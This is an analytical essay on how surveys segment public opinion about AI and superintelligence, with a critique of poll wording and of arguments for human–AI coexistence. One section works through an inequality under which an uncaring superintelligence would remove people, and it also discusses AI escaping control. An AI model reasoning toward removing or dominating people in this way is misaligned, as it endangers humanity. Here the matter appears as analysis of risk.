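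The label "indifferent" needs similar care. In *Whose AI?*, it describes people who expected little benefit or harm from AI. That belief about the technology fits the indifference view only if the people who hold it also don't worry about AI. The indifferent segment is also the smallest of the five, perhaps because people who never think about AI often give moderate answers when interviewed. If so, some of these people would be in the "ambiguous" or "tepid" segments.

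### Whether the groups differ in kind or in degree

Latent class analysis will divide a population into classes whether people differ in kind or only in degree. If worry about AI varied smoothly from none to extreme, the analysis would still produce as many classes as the researcher asked for, but they would be ranges on a single scale.

One way to check whether the classes differ in kind or only in degree is to rank them on every question. If they differ only in degree, the ranking should stay much the same throughout, but if they differ in kind, a class that ranks high on some questions should rank low on others.

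By this test, the classes that Rafe and colleagues found are mostly slices. For all six risks, the typical answer was "somewhat concerned" among Moderate Skeptics, "very concerned" among Concerned Pragmatists and "extremely concerned" in the Extreme Alarm class. The AI Ambivalent class was the least concerned. Distrust of AI to make important decisions largely follows the same order, at 46% of Moderate Skeptics, 68% of Concerned Pragmatists and 79% of the Extreme Alarm class. The classes match the answer options so closely that they may partly reflect which words people prefer to choose. Someone who habitually ticks "extremely" would be in the Extreme Alarm class even if she felt no more strongly than someone who ticks "very".

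The researchers nevertheless conclude that Americans form "qualitatively distinct subgroups" rather than a range from low to high concern. Their best evidence is a question about whether AI or people drive better. The class that rated human drivers most favourably compared with AI was Moderate Skeptics, who were only somewhat concerned about AI, rather than Extreme Alarm. The researchers attribute this to Moderate Skeptics having the second-highest distrust of AI, but in their own figures two of the other three classes were more distrustful. The differences in driving ratings were also small, with class averages between 2.32 and 2.64 on a four-point scale.

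Two of their other results fit the idea that worry varies smoothly. The BIC kept falling as they added classes, as it would if they were cutting a continuous scale into thinner slices. Also, 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated local independence, so within a class, people who were more worried about one thing still tended to be more worried about another. The researchers attribute these violations to the questions' answer formats. That may be right, but then the formats also influenced the answers used to build the classes.

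In several checks, they found much the same four classes when they left out any single question or analysed Republicans and Democrats separately. The classes are therefore reproducible, but they may still not be distinct kinds, because dividing a continuous scale into groups would also give reproducible results.

*It's not the AI, it's us* (He, 2025) also found an ordered set of groups, using a different method and older data from 10,260 American adults whom Pew surveyed in November 2021. The study averaged each person's excitement or concern about six uses of AI, did the same for six ways of enhancing human abilities, and sorted people into three groups by those two averages. The groups ranked in the same order, from least to most concerned, on technologies as different as driverless cars and brain implants. Averaging makes this result more likely, because someone who loves one use of AI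 and hates another gets the same score as someone who has no strong feelings about either.

The studies that asked about benefits as well as harms found clearer differences in kind between groups. The negative and ambivalent segments in *Whose AI?* both saw substantial risks, but they disagreed about the benefits. In Sweden, 60% of optimists and 30% of ambivalents expected AI to greatly improve living standards, while 21% of optimists and 70% of ambivalents expected mass unemployment. A survey that asks only about worries cannot find such differences. This also weakens the observation by Rafe and colleagues that neither American study found a purely positive group. Only one of their nine questions let people say they were excited about AI, and a question about concern over job losses gives people little chance to show enthusiasm.

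Slices of a continuum can still be useful. Doctors distinguish mild fevers from high ones, although body temperature is continuous, because the distinction helps them decide what to do. But a high fever can become a mild one by the next day, whereas the companion, threat and indifference views involve different expectations, and changing them would take different arguments. The American classes based on Pew's questions provide little evidence about whether people divide into these three groups.

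### Whether anyone asked about superintelligence

Of these segmentations, only the Swedish study used a question about superintelligence to form its groups. From June to October 2024, Fors Connolly and colleagues asked whether AI development would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", and respondents could say only that it would or would not. About 34% said it would, including fewer than 10% who expected this within ten years. The estimated probability of saying so was 11% among optimists and 65% among ambivalents.

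The question combines the predictions that superintelligence will exist and that people will be unable to control it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has to answer "will not", as does someone who expects it to arrive and remain a loyal partner. The survey therefore grouped a common form of the companion view with a common form of disbelief. Someone who expects a benevolent but uncontrollable superintelligence has to answer "will", which the analysis counted as a negative expectation.

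Some respondents may also have answered without a clear picture of what superintelligence would involve. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines that could do every kind of job as well as humans (28%). Someone could consistently expect only the first, since a superintelligence without a good robot body might be worse than humans at jobs like plumbing. But some people probably reacted more to the vivid idea of uncontrollable machines. The researchers say it is unclear how informed the public's answers are.

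Some skeptics are worried too. Their probability of expecting a very large deterioration of democracy was 28%, twice that of the optimists. They were also less educated than the optimists and considered themselves less knowledgeable about AI, so the class may include people who know little about the subject as well as people who have considered it and are unconvinced. Most optimists did not expect to lose control of superintelligence, so on that subject some of them may fit the indifference view better than many skeptics do.

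The questions in the other studies covered nearer or narrower matters. The six specific concerns in the Pew survey that Rafe and colleagues used were bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. None was about losing control of AI. The Extreme Alarm class was alarmed mainly about impersonation and privacy, for which 94% chose "extremely concerned". Some members may also fear superintelligence, but others may never have considered it, so these answers don't show that 29% of Americans hold the threat view.

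### Groups made for campaigns and clients

Academics usually want to describe the public. Campaigners and companies want to know whom to approach and what to say, and this affects which groups they look for.

Diffusion's *California AI Compass* divided 1,400 adults into five "mindsets" using a survey from April and May 2025. The research organisation worked with TechEquity Collaborative, Lake Research Partners and Voss Strategy. The study first used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, to pick the most informative questions on values, perceived risks and feelings about AI. It then used k-means clustering, which places each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own. Someone on the border between two groups therefore counts as fully as someone in the middle of one, whereas latent class analysis would give each person a probability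 of belonging to each group.

Diffusion tried four, five and six groups and chose five because they were the easiest to interpret. It judged the options partly by their relevance to policy and looked for profiles such as "base support" and "strong opposition", which a campaign for regulation would need. The report recommends concentrating on the Pragmatic Skeptics (14%) and Alarmed Populists (19%), whom it calls "our best bet for building momentum".

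The Alarmed Populists are the closest of the five groups to the threat view. Almost all (96%) were more concerned than excited about AI's future, and one said it could end civilisation. When Diffusion asked people to explain AI to a friend, about 30% of this group used images from myth or science fiction. However, they directed much of their anger at powerful people and companies, so some may be more worried about who controls AI than about whether anyone can control it.

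Among the Market Optimists (14%), 23% likened AI to a person or a body, for example "an artificial person helping you work out your problems". This is the closest result to the companion view in any of these surveys, but it came from an open question that Diffusion did not use to form the groups. The Hopeful Regulators (23%) were nearly as excited about AI but wanted government to control it.

In the largest group, the Cautiously Disengaged (30%), 63% of members were concerned about AI's future, so the group fits the indifference view less well than its name suggests. Stone (2025), in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, explains that they do not see AI as relevant to their own lives. He also calls them "civically engaged in general", but Diffusion's full report ranks their civic engagement lowest of the five groups. Only his description would lead a campaigner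 to expect these people to attend meetings once convinced that AI matters.

Diffusion later used latent class analysis for the British survey on which Stone based *The UK AI Compass*, and gives the details in *UK Compass*. According to Diffusion's summary, *UK AI Compass*, YouGov collected the data in November and December 2025, and the Minderoo Foundation was a partner in the project. The researchers kept the Californian groups but split the disengaged into an Uncertain Middle (11.1%) and Disengaged Traditionalists (24.1%). They report that the British groups closely resembled the Californian ones, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds because they deliberately kept the earlier structure.

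The split is still useful. About a quarter of the Uncertain Middle could not say whether they were excited or concerned, while most Disengaged Traditionalists had made up their minds. Of the Traditionalists, 83% were concerned, compared with 69% of all British adults, although only 31% had used AI and very few were thinking about it. The Market Optimists were the least concerned group, with 27% concerned, and most of them used AI. In Britain, then, the people who were unconcerned were mostly not the people who paid little attention.

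Diffusion also ran five focus groups in April 2026 and sorted the 48 participants by whether they thought institutions could still act on AI. It classed 13 as activated, 9 as resigned and 26 as a mixture. Resignation is one reason people may be unconcerned, and the surveys' groups do not isolate it. But Diffusion held no focus group for Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest group, so the focus groups reveal little about why they pay so little attention.

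In a three-stage study in 2023 and 2024 that combined surveys with qualitative research, the polling company YouGov sorted Americans into consumer segments based on their attitudes, understanding and use of AI. *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* describes 37% as AI optimists, 34% as AI abstainers and 29% as "AI ignorant". These segments don't neatly match the three views, because the first name refers to a hopeful attitude, the second to not using AI and the third to not understanding it. People may abstain because they are afraid, which would suggest the threat view, but they may also abstain because they object on principle or have no use for a chatbot, which would not.

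The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit organisation that wants the public to make responsible AI a priority, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identified five groups that were closest to taking civic action on AI. Two of the foundation's staff later co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the paper about which messages mobilise people. Looking for people who are ready to act makes sense for that purpose, but the resulting groups do not cover the whole public, and people who don't care are the least likely to appear in them.

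### How the groups compare

The last column of the table shows which of the three views is closest to each group's. Most of the matches are loose, and the table leaves out groups that match none of the views.

| Survey | Questions used | Groups and sizes | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, US, 2020 | Risks and benefits of AI | Negative 33.3%, ambivalent 28.5%, tepid 24.0%, ambiguous 7.5%, indifferent 6.6% | Threat: negative. Indifference: indifferent |
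| He, US, 2021 | Excitement or concern about AI and human enhancement | Three levels of concern | Threat: most concerned |
| YouGov, US, 2023–24 | Attitudes, understanding and use | Optimists 37%, abstainers 34%, "AI ignorant" 29% | Companion: some optimists. Threat: some abstainers. Indifference: "AI ignorant" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Five possible effects of AI, including uncontrollable superintelligence | Optimists 46.7%, ambivalents 42.2%, skeptics 11.2% | Companion: some optimists. Threat: ambivalents. Indifference: skeptics and some optimists |
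| Rafe and colleagues, US, 2024 | Six specific concerns; excitement, trust and regulation | Concerned Pragmatists 42.8%, Extreme Alarm 29.1%, Moderate Skeptics 17.5%, AI Ambivalent 10.6% | Threat: Extreme Alarm. Indifference: some AI Ambivalent |
| Diffusion, California, 2025 | Values, worldviews, perceived risks and feelings | Cautiously Disengaged 30%, Hopeful Regulators 23%, Alarmed Populists 19%, Market Optimists 14%, Pragmatic Skeptics 14% | Companion: some Market Optimists. Threat: Alarmed Populists. Indifference: some Cautiously Disengaged |
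| Seismic Foundation, US and Europe, 2025 | Public concerns about AI | Five groups closest to civic action | Threat: probably, for some members |
| Diffusion, UK, 2025 | Concern, excitement, trust, pace and who benefits | Disengaged Traditionalists 24.1%, Alarmed Populists 19.5%, Market Optimists 16.3%, Pragmatic Sceptics 16.3%, Hopeful Regulators 12.8%, Uncertain Middle 11.1% | Companion: some Market Optimists. Threat: Alarmed Populists. Indifference: some Market Optimists and Uncertain Middle |

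No survey grouped respondents by whether they thought people and AI could be partners or friends, so none can be used to estimate how common the companion view is.

The group that sounds most indifferent ranges in size from 6.6% in *Whose AI?* to 30% in California. In Britain, Diffusion split its disengaged category into two groups that add up to 35%. The surveys differ in country and date, but how they define indifference probably matters more. Researchers who look for people who expect little from AI or worry little about its risks find small groups, at 7–11%. Researchers who look for people who know little about AI or pay it little attention find groups of around 30% or more, and many people in those groups say they are concerned when asked.

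The shopkeeper who has heard of superintelligence but has more pressing concerns, such as rent, could land in very different groups depending on the survey. If he picks the middle option throughout, he would probably be ambiguous in *Whose AI?*, a Moderate Skeptic in the Pew data and part of the Uncertain Middle in Britain. YouGov might class him as ignorant. The Swedish survey had no middle option, so he would have to guess whether machines will escape human control, and that guess would partly determine his group.

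## What people say when polls ask about superintelligence directly

Some pollsters ask everyone a single question about superintelligence, or about AI ending humanity, instead of sorting people into classes. They avoid having to decide how many classes there are or what to call them, but the result depends heavily on which answers they offer. In autumn 2026, the share of Americans who appeared to fear that AI could end humanity was 73%, 63% or 33%, depending on the poll.

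### How a superintelligence would treat people

From 1 to 4 December 2023, YouGov surveyed 2,082 British adults online and asked how a hypothetical superintelligence would treat people. YouGov's article describes such a system as more intellectually capable than even the smartest humans. In the survey, 42% expected it to treat people poorly, 15% expected it to treat them well, and the remaining 43% gave neither answer.

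The 15% is a useful hint of how many Britons might have held the companion view, but being treated well doesn't require partnership. A superintelligence could look after people as owners look after pets, or it could follow orders. "Poorly" is just as broad, since it covers both an AI that hates people and an indifferent one that builds over their farmland.

In the same survey, 26% were comfortable with an AI more intelligent than the average human and 60% were not. YouGov called this system a superintelligence too, although an AI slightly smarter than the average person would be far less capable than one that outdoes the smartest people. Together, the two results show that at least 18% of the sample were uncomfortable with the weaker system but did not expect the stronger one to treat people poorly. They may have been thinking of their jobs, or disliked the idea without having a particular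 outcome in mind.

American researchers had asked about both danger and moral standing earlier that year. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a think tank, ran in main waves in 2021 and 2023. For the supplement, the researchers surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 and balanced the sample to match the census. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Support for AI safety measures was strong, and most people expected AI to match or surpass humans within a few years. The researchers left "superintelligence" undefined to get reactions to the word itself, so two people who gave the same date may have had different machines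 in mind.

Respondents who saw more existential risk in AI tended to trust AIs less and to care less about how people treat AIs. Pauketat and colleagues had found a similar trade-off between caution and moral concern in the 2021 and 2023 waves. Field's experts showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Among the American public, then, attitudes like the companion and threat views seem to be negatively correlated, though some people could still score high on both.

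Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers designed their measures. They scored how much "mind" people saw in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by whether people thought the models were friendly and upheld human values. Anyone who believes that will see less risk. Concern for AIs' treatment is a fairer test, because it was measured by whether people agreed, for example, that torturing robots or AIs is wrong. People who saw more risk scored lower on that too.

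### Two surveys from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has published very different kinds of surveys. In one, *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. Respondents also chose among twelve possible futures from his book *Life 3.0*. Few polls cover what people want as well as what they fear. Tegmark introduced his main question with short arguments for and against superintelligence.

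However, the survey accompanied the book and was open to anyone, so its respondents selected themselves. The page shows the first 14,866 responses. A sample that large has little random error, but its size does not correct for the fact that people who had never heard of Tegmark or did not care, like the shopkeeper, were unlikely to take part. The survey therefore cannot show how many people in any country want superintelligence, and it is especially unsuited to measuring indifference.

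The institute's 2025 survey was an ordinary opinion poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes interviews with 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October, conducted online through text messages and a survey panel. The firm says it selected respondents randomly and weighted the sample to represent the population. People could ignore the text message, but they did not seek out the survey out of interest in the subject.

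Later that October, the institute announced that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, more like the oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation. It published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence the same month. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a poll wrong, but it is a reason to check which options respondents were given. Many people would probably prefer government oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation for any product.

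### Three American polls in autumn 2026

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Several pollsters then asked Americans about the danger.

Politico commissioned its poll from Public First, a research firm in London. The Blaze reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish report from Interia, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. These figures leave out 15% of the sample, who probably did not know.

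Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked about the risk that the growth of AI could cause human extinction. The Pulse of NH carried ABC's account of the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

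| Poll | Date and sample | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults, online | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
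| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High 33% |

The 33% in the ABC poll is far below the figures that made headlines, 63% for Politico and 73% for Quinnipiac, probably because the pollsters counted different answers rather than because alarm collapsed within a month. Politico's figure includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's includes everyone at least somewhat concerned. If only the strongest answers count, the results are 37% for Politico (almost certain or significant), 38% for Quinnipiac (very concerned) and 33% for ABC.

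This comparison assumes that ABC's respondents had a middle option, and the matching questions about benefits suggest they did. When asked whether AI would make people more productive, 20% said there was a big chance and 38% said "little or no chance", which leaves 42% who chose something in between or gave no answer. Some ABC respondents who did not call extinction a high risk would presumably have told Politico that it was a moderate one.

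Politico and Quinnipiac also roughly agree at the other end of the scale, where 22% saw little or no risk and 25% had little or no concern. Together, the results suggest that somewhat more than a third of Americans took the danger very seriously, a little under a quarter dismissed it, and the rest were in the middle or undecided. The comparison is limited, because people who see a significant risk might not say they are strongly concerned, and vice versa.

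None of the three questions, as reported, mentioned superintelligence. "Future AI systems" could include anything from a slightly better chatbot to a machine that outthinks humanity. A respondent who fears that a fairly ordinary AI will help someone start a nuclear war could give the same answer as the electrician.

Relying on news reports introduces further errors. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an account of the Politico poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, says that a third of respondents saw a moderate risk. But The Blaze and Interia both give 26%, the only figure consistent with the total of 63%.

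### How wording changes the size of each group

The librarian, who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, would be hard to classify from these polls. She could tell Politico that the risk was significant, since one in ten is enormous when everyone's life is at stake, or that it was very small, since she expects humanity to survive. "High risk" in the ABC poll is ambiguous in the same way. None of these answers has a number attached, so people with the same estimate may choose different answers.

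Fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely, which is a less ambiguous question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The librarian would not be among them, but she could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned, because concern requires only that an outcome be possible and bad. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to agree. Jain's poll also came before the September warnings, so some of the gap may reflect a change in opinion.

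Without a middle option, people who are unsure have to pick a side. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters polled from 28 February to 2 March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Those answers add up to 99%, so the poll evidently had no "somewhat concerned" option, which 35% of Americans chose in Quinnipiac's poll. The shopkeeper would have been somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and probably unconcerned in Fox's. The polls also differed in date, population and the outcome they described, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the missing option.

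How the threat view divides by party also changes from poll to poll. In the Fox News poll, Republicans were among the groups most concerned about AI taking control, at 58%. In the ABC poll, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Losing control may worry conservatives more than extinction does, or Republicans may have followed President Trump, who called the warnings a hoax in September. Both the wording and the political situation changed between the polls, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

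Some pollsters have people choose between AI and other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war and 34% climate change. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but ranks it fourth would not be counted as worried about AI in such a poll, although she would be in any of the autumn polls.

When a pollster instead asks people to rate a series of statements one at a time, they can agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo that October. Most thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so more than a tenth must have given both answers. Both could be true, since people could destroy themselves with a machine less intelligent than they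 are. But some respondents were probably judging whether each statement sounded plausible on its own, rather than describing a single future.

Whether a question gives a time frame also matters. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults separate questions about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. The autumn 2026 questions, as reported, gave no date. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction before 2030 and someone who expects it in three centuries could both have told Politico that it was almost certain, but they would have very different reasons to act.

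### What "don't know" means

People who answer "don't know" are as mixed a group as those who choose a middle answer. Some are indifferent, but others may have concluded that nobody can know.

When the Politico poll asked about pausing AI development, 22% of the whole sample did not know, according to The Blaze, compared with only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. The figure must therefore have been well above 22% among everyone else, most of whom presumably had not voted for president. "Don't know" answers partly reflect distance from politics in general, and someone who never answers political questions may still be very worried about AI.

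How researchers handle "no opinion" answers can change the result considerably. Pauketat and colleagues calculated agreement with their statements only among respondents who had an opinion. If 30 people in 100 agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, 30 disagreed and 40 had no opinion, this method would give a figure of 50% agreement. This is a legitimate way to describe people who have made up their minds, but it excludes many who might hold the indifference view.

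People who give a definite answer to a poll can also be indifferent to the issue. In the poll that Jain discusses, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2% did both, so most of the people who prioritized AI apparently had some other reason. But the headline's claim that the 25% "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who is worried about AI and can name only two issues may still choose rent and her mother's medical bills.

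### Whether people fear AI or its users

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 52% were more worried about humans using AI, and 33% were more worried about AI agents. 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

The threat view, as defined here, includes everyone who expects advanced AI to endanger people, even if they disagree about whether it can be controlled. A person who mainly fears terrorists or governments with powerful AI may be frightened because she expects the AI to do exactly what its owner wants. The electrician expects that nobody will be able to control it. A method for making AI perfectly obedient would reassure him and might alarm her. Even if everyone who was more worried about AI agents was also concerned about human survival, they would make up at most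 45% of the 73% who were concerned, so most of that group cannot be described as chiefly fearing AI itself.

Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between AI acting on its own and people misusing it, so the share of Americans who fear AI acting on its own could be larger than the third who chose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that asked about each danger separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using them to harm others, so many must have worried about both. Misuse was the more common worry in both polls. Together they suggest that fear of autonomous AI is widespread, but that only a minority fear it most.

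The forced choice also led some people who were not worried about human survival to name a greater danger. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no concern about survival, yet only 14% said there would be no harm or had no opinion when asked to choose between the two dangers. This group therefore includes at least a tenth of Americans, who may have been thinking of lesser harms, such as fraud.

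### Whether to keep building it

Answers about what companies should do depend just as much on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted to continue and the rest did not know. The poll had no option to slow down, so people who wanted that had to choose between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, mainly because most thought the United States had to compete with China and many hoped for medical discoveries.

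People may also choose a pause without being afraid. In Cumhuriyet's Turkish translation, the pause option in the Politico poll was that AI had reached "a good enough level" and companies should suspend development to reduce the risks. That wording might appeal to somebody who is happy with the chatbot she already has. Landymore's paraphrase, that AI is advanced enough that development should pause, sounds more like a warning.

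Support for keeping AI under human control was more widespread. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten Americans wanted this. Their preference fits both the electrician's fears and the hopes of someone who expects a useful tool. It is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of the companion view, in which AIs are fellow beings with a claim to run their own lives.

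### How far the American picture travels

British opinion probably broadly resembles American opinion. British answers were already pessimistic in December 2023, long before the warnings of 2026, and two years later most British adults in Diffusion's survey were concerned about AI. A third of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence, which is close to the share of Americans who gave the strongest answers in autumn 2026. That may be a coincidence, since losing control of a machine need not lead to extinction.

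The American results are a much weaker guide to opinion in Asia. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. That finding is about AI in general, and people who like today's AI tools may still fear superintelligence. But given this difference, we can't safely assume that a third of Indians or Chinese would also call extinction a high risk. Lower concern in some countries may also reflect unfamiliarity with AI, as in Pew's 37-country survey.

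Indifference is especially hard to compare across countries, because many international polls reach only people who use the internet. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online for Google in 21 countries, including India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, in September and October 2025. An online sample leaves out relatively few people in Japan or South Korea but a large part of the population in India, and the people left out there are the least likely to have heard of superintelligence.

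## The companion view and what it neglects

The nurse, who hopes for a tireless colleague, could point to how pleasant today's chatbots are. There are better arguments for coexistence, including one that doesn't assume a superintelligence would like people or share their goals.

### Mutual advantage

This argument starts from how living things with conflicting goals usually get on. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Extermination is rare by comparison, and defenders of the argument see no reason to expect anything different from AI. Greater capability would make it easier to destroy people, but also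 easier to cooperate with them or stay out of their way. A superintelligence could also talk to people to arrange cooperation, which people have never been able to do with ants.

Plankton are a poor precedent for companionship with AI, because people ignore plankton and don't treat them as partners. People have destroyed many rainforest species without intending to, and an uncaring AI could do the same to people. Counting every species that people ignore also makes peace look more common than it is between creatures that need the same land.

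The claim about capability can be checked by writing out the choice. An AI that cared only about its own goals would leave people in place if

b − c > r − d

Here b is the value of what people do for the AI, and c is the effort of dealing with them. The value of the land, energy and materials they use is r, and d is the effort of removing them, including overcoming any resistance. The argument is right that greater intelligence lowers both c and d, but it would probably lower b too, because a more capable machine can do more for itself. Suppose b is 10, c is 4, r is 12 and d is 8. Then b − c is 6 and r − d is 4, so the AI leaves people alone. If b falls to 5 and both c and d fall to 2, b − c is 3 and r − d is 10, so the AI removes them.

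Defenders of the argument suggest that people could make themselves useful by training robots, but that work would end once the robots were trained. An AI that valued people for their own sake would have a further reason to keep them, which could outweigh everything else, but intelligence alone would not make an AI value people in this way.

Even if the argument succeeds, the result may not be what the nurse has in mind. The argument allows for an AI that domesticates people, leaving them in a situation like that of Bengal cats, which no longer need to hunt for food.

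### Shared control

In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft book on dangerous technologies, the historian Michael Bess (2018) calls coexistence "Plan B". He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until its makers can show that it is stable and obedient, but he doubts they will wait.

Bess's hopeful scenario has four conditions. The machines must not improve themselves explosively, and engineers must find a way to keep them obedient. No company or country can monopolize them, and governments must stop racing one another and regulate AI together. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be 24%. Bess gives no probabilities, but he admits he has "no clue" how engineers would reconcile obedience with autonomy.

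He illustrates the scenario with a story set in 2119, when the United Nations holds the world's intelligent robots in trust for humanity. An investigator named Bruce hunts for people building forbidden superintelligences, and the robots find most of the suspects. The robots also devise most of the world's laws and policies, which human delegates debate and then adopt. Bruce insists on making his own coffee, although the household robot makes it better.

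Intelligence makes these robots useful, but law, inspection and common ownership prevent anyone from using them to rule the world. The robots are also closer to servants than partners, since people keep the right to overrule them.

### Humility by design

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) accepts that superintelligence would bring a significant chance of human extinction. He is less certain of disaster than some writers, partly because he thinks engineers might build a system that is humble, cautious and multilateral.

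A humble system would recognise that it could be wrong, even when arguing with someone who knows far less. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who could easily out-argue a student about Kant but still accepts that the student may be right. A cautious system would try a small step, watch what happened and wait before taking another. A multilateral system would seek other people's support before acting and would not manipulate them to get it.

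These qualities address a problem with an agent that does whatever it thinks best. If one person can bring about an outcome alone, it may happen even though 99% of people oppose it, and a superintelligence could bring about a great many outcomes alone.

Schwitzgebel shows that intelligence is compatible with humility, but not that it produces humility. Engineers would have to know how to instil humility and how to verify it, and their competitors would have to do the same. Humility about facts is also different from concern for people, since a system could doubt its predictions while pursuing a terrible goal. The "others" whose support it sought could include other superintelligences, which might outvote humanity.

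He also considers a Daoist version, in which a superintelligence values people much as a nature lover values wild animals and mostly leaves them alone. Park rangers can be very fond of deer and still cull them, and a commenter on the post objected that valuing people in this way could give an AI almost unlimited licence to "manage" them.

### Who sees a mind in the machine

People may also come to the companion view without any of these arguments, because they see AI as something like a person, a tendency psychologists call anthropomorphism. A related measure, mind perception, is the extent to which people think a system can feel or reason.

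In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed answers from 2,401 American adults in the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs, meaning AIs that can suffer or be happy, were widespread. They rated six forecasts from 1 to 5, including whether people would treat these AIs cruelly and whether AI welfare would be an important social issue. The researchers then used regression to estimate how answers varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant.

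Anthropomorphism and mind perception both predicted higher ratings for all six forecasts. People who saw more of a mind in AI expected its welfare to matter more, but they also expected more cruelty and exploitation. These answers are consistent, since AIs would need advocates most if people treated them badly. But a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern. The full set of characteristics explained from 12% of the variation in ratings (for labour exploitation) to 40% (for the need to campaign for AI rights).

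All six forecasts concern how people will treat AIs, so they cannot show who expects AIs to treat people well. The same data do show that people who perceived more mind in AI felt less threatened by it, but the correlation was only −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For anthropomorphism it was −0.10. Seeing a mind in a machine therefore barely predicts whether someone finds it threatening. The electrician could easily believe that a superintelligence would have feelings and still fear it.

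### What metaphors reveal

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited about 1,000 people a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 and analysed 11,790 answers. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers refined the groups into 20 common metaphors. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each. Only 2% of answers compared AI to a friend, although a question about how AI works doesn't really invite people to describe a relationship.

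The researchers also scored every answer for human-likeness and warmth. For human-likeness, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For warmth, software measured whether the answer was closer in meaning to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while a similar score for competence fell by 8%.

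Warmth and competence were among the best predictors of whether people trusted AI and were willing to use it. Demographics and current use explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. Using a helpful chatbot could produce both warm images and trust, so these results don't show that the images cause the trust.

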